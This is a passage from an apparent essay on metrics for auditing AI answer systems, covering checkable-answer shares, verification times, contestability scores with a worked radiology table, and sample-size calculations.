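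Another possible indicator is the median time a person needs to confirm or refute a claim. The checkable share treats each claim as either checkable or not, however long checking takes. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. A median is often better than an average here because researchers can calculate it even when some people give up, as long as fewer than half do. Those people are counted as needing longer than the time limit. Researchers should report the times for true and false claims separately, since refuting a claim usually takes longer. They also need to record whether people reached the right conclusion, because otherwise careless checking would look better simply for being fast.

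For disputes, the most useful figure is the share of sound challenges that lead to a correction. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) defines contestability in terms of reversing decisions that the person affected believes are wrong. It distinguishes this from helping people get a better decision next time when they accept the current one. A loan applicant who says the bank recorded the wrong income is challenging the decision, but one who asks how much to save before reapplying is not.

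Suppose a company receives 100 challenges, of which independent reviewers judge 40 to be sound. It makes a correction in response to 30 of the sound challenges (75%) and also accepts 6 of the 60 unsound ones (10%). Both percentages are necessary, because a company that accepted every challenge would score 100% on the first. The reversal rate for Medicare appeals is a different measure, because nobody had independently sorted the appeals into sound and unsound ones.

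Auditors could also count the share of citations that lead to independent sources. They would have to find out where the claim on each cited page came from, because pages on different websites may have one origin. The Decoder notes that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common among 5,380 sources that Google cited in Oumi's test. A Facebook post might come from a health agency or from someone copying a rumour, so the site's name does not show whether the post is independent. Tracing claims takes longer than checking whether a citation supports the answer.

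### One score or a profile

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score for how well people can challenge an AI system. On its Contestability Assessment Scale, which runs from 0 to 1, an organisation rates its own system on eight properties by filling in a questionnaire. It divides each property's score by the maximum possible, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results. One of the paper's examples is a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays.

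| Property | Weight | Score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to challenges | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability of decisions | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptation to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of making a challenge | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
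| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The system scores more than half of the available points even though patients have no formal way to appeal and only clinicians can challenge a result. Moreira and colleagues call its safeguards minimal, but it gets full marks for them because safeguards can only be scored 0 or 1. A system that allowed no challenges at all could still score 0.81, losing 0.12 for openness and perhaps another 0.07 for ease.

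The questionnaire also measures procedures more than results. Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes how often challenges succeed for the group with the lowest success rate. The eight scores do not include this rate, although an organisation can earn a point for letting users see statistics on past challenges.

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective and allow others to add properties or change the weights. The questionnaire is useful as a checklist, which a hospital could use to check whether patients can appeal and who audits the system. The total score is less useful. For a system that scores loan applications, the published total is 0.44, but the points in its table add up to 0.513. For a news recommendation system, the published total is 0.32, but the points add up to 0.376. Readers can find these mistakes only because the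 paper includes the separate scores.

The radiology example supports Karnatak and colleagues' recommendation of a profile that reports each condition separately, because good record-keeping does not help a patient who has no way to appeal. A profile is harder to use when a hospital has to choose among ten systems, but the hospital can set a minimum for each property and reject any system that falls below one. Vardi and Sedoc's grades work similarly, since a recommendation that fails an early test cannot make up for it later. Setting the minimums still takes judgement, but people can see and dispute each one.

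The share of answers that can be checked is usable as one indicator among several. It measures whether people have ways to check answers, and needs to appear with figures for how well people use them and whether sound challenges succeed.

### How to measure it

Auditors should first define "checkable." For a health chatbot, they might count an answer as checkable if an adult without medical training could confirm or refute its central claim within two minutes, using a cited page or a source they could easily find. They would then sample at random from the answers people actually received.

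Suppose they draw 400 factual answers from the chatbot with low-stakes and high-stakes groups, and 318 are checkable, or 79.5%. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.795 ± 1.96 × √(0.795 × 0.205 ÷ 400) = 0.795 ± 0.040

The interval therefore runs from 75.5% to 83.5%. If auditors drew another 400 answers a month later, a change of less than about 5.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

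A simple random sample would contain only about 40 high-stakes answers. With a true share of 30%, the margin of error for that group would be about 14 points. If the auditors instead drew 200 answers from each group, that margin would fall to about 6 points. They could still estimate the overall share by weighting the groups by their true proportions, 10% and 90%. The margin for that estimate would grow only slightly, to about 4.5 points.

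Evaluators who count claims instead of answers need to allow for unsupported claims occurring together in the same answer. For example, 400 answers with ten claims each contain 4,000 claims, but if the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, these carry about as much information as 1,400 independent claims.

An AI could grade all 400 answers, with people grading 50 from each group. About 35 of the 50 high-stakes answers would be uncheckable, so the estimate of how often the AI wrongly passes uncheckable answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The published interval must include this uncertainty. Two people should grade each answer separately, and some graders should resemble the intended users, because an expert may find a page clearer than a patient does.

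The auditors also need to repeat the measurement, since the same question can produce different citations on different days. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent sets of 200 questions to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini every day for nine days and, in another test, every ten minutes. The citations varied even when the cited pages had hardly changed. In one sample about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped (5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%), so the lead was uncertain. Auditors who measure on a single day could mistake ordinary variation for progress. Repeating some questions would show how much the system varies, while adding new ones would make it harder for a company to prepare for the test.

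Outsiders can do part of this work, but it is laborious. Xu and colleagues had to build a program that typed searches with random pauses and tried again, up to 20 times, when Google asked it to prove it was human. They recommend that companies either give researchers a way to collect data for audits or agree to share it. Even with such access to the product, researchers would not know what ordinary users asked, which links they opened or which complaints led to corrections, because only the companies hold those records.

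Surveys are a poor replacement for this indicator. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of references to works that do not exist, reports that 86.7% of survey respondents said they verified references, while 41.5% admitted to risky practices. It suggests that people may overstate how careful they are.

A company could keep conversations private by letting auditors grade them on its own systems and publish only the totals. The auditors would have to draw the sample themselves, because otherwise the company could choose conversations that make it look good. Even complete records wouldn't show that a user checked a medicine's dose on the packet, so auditors would still need volunteers to record what they do offline.
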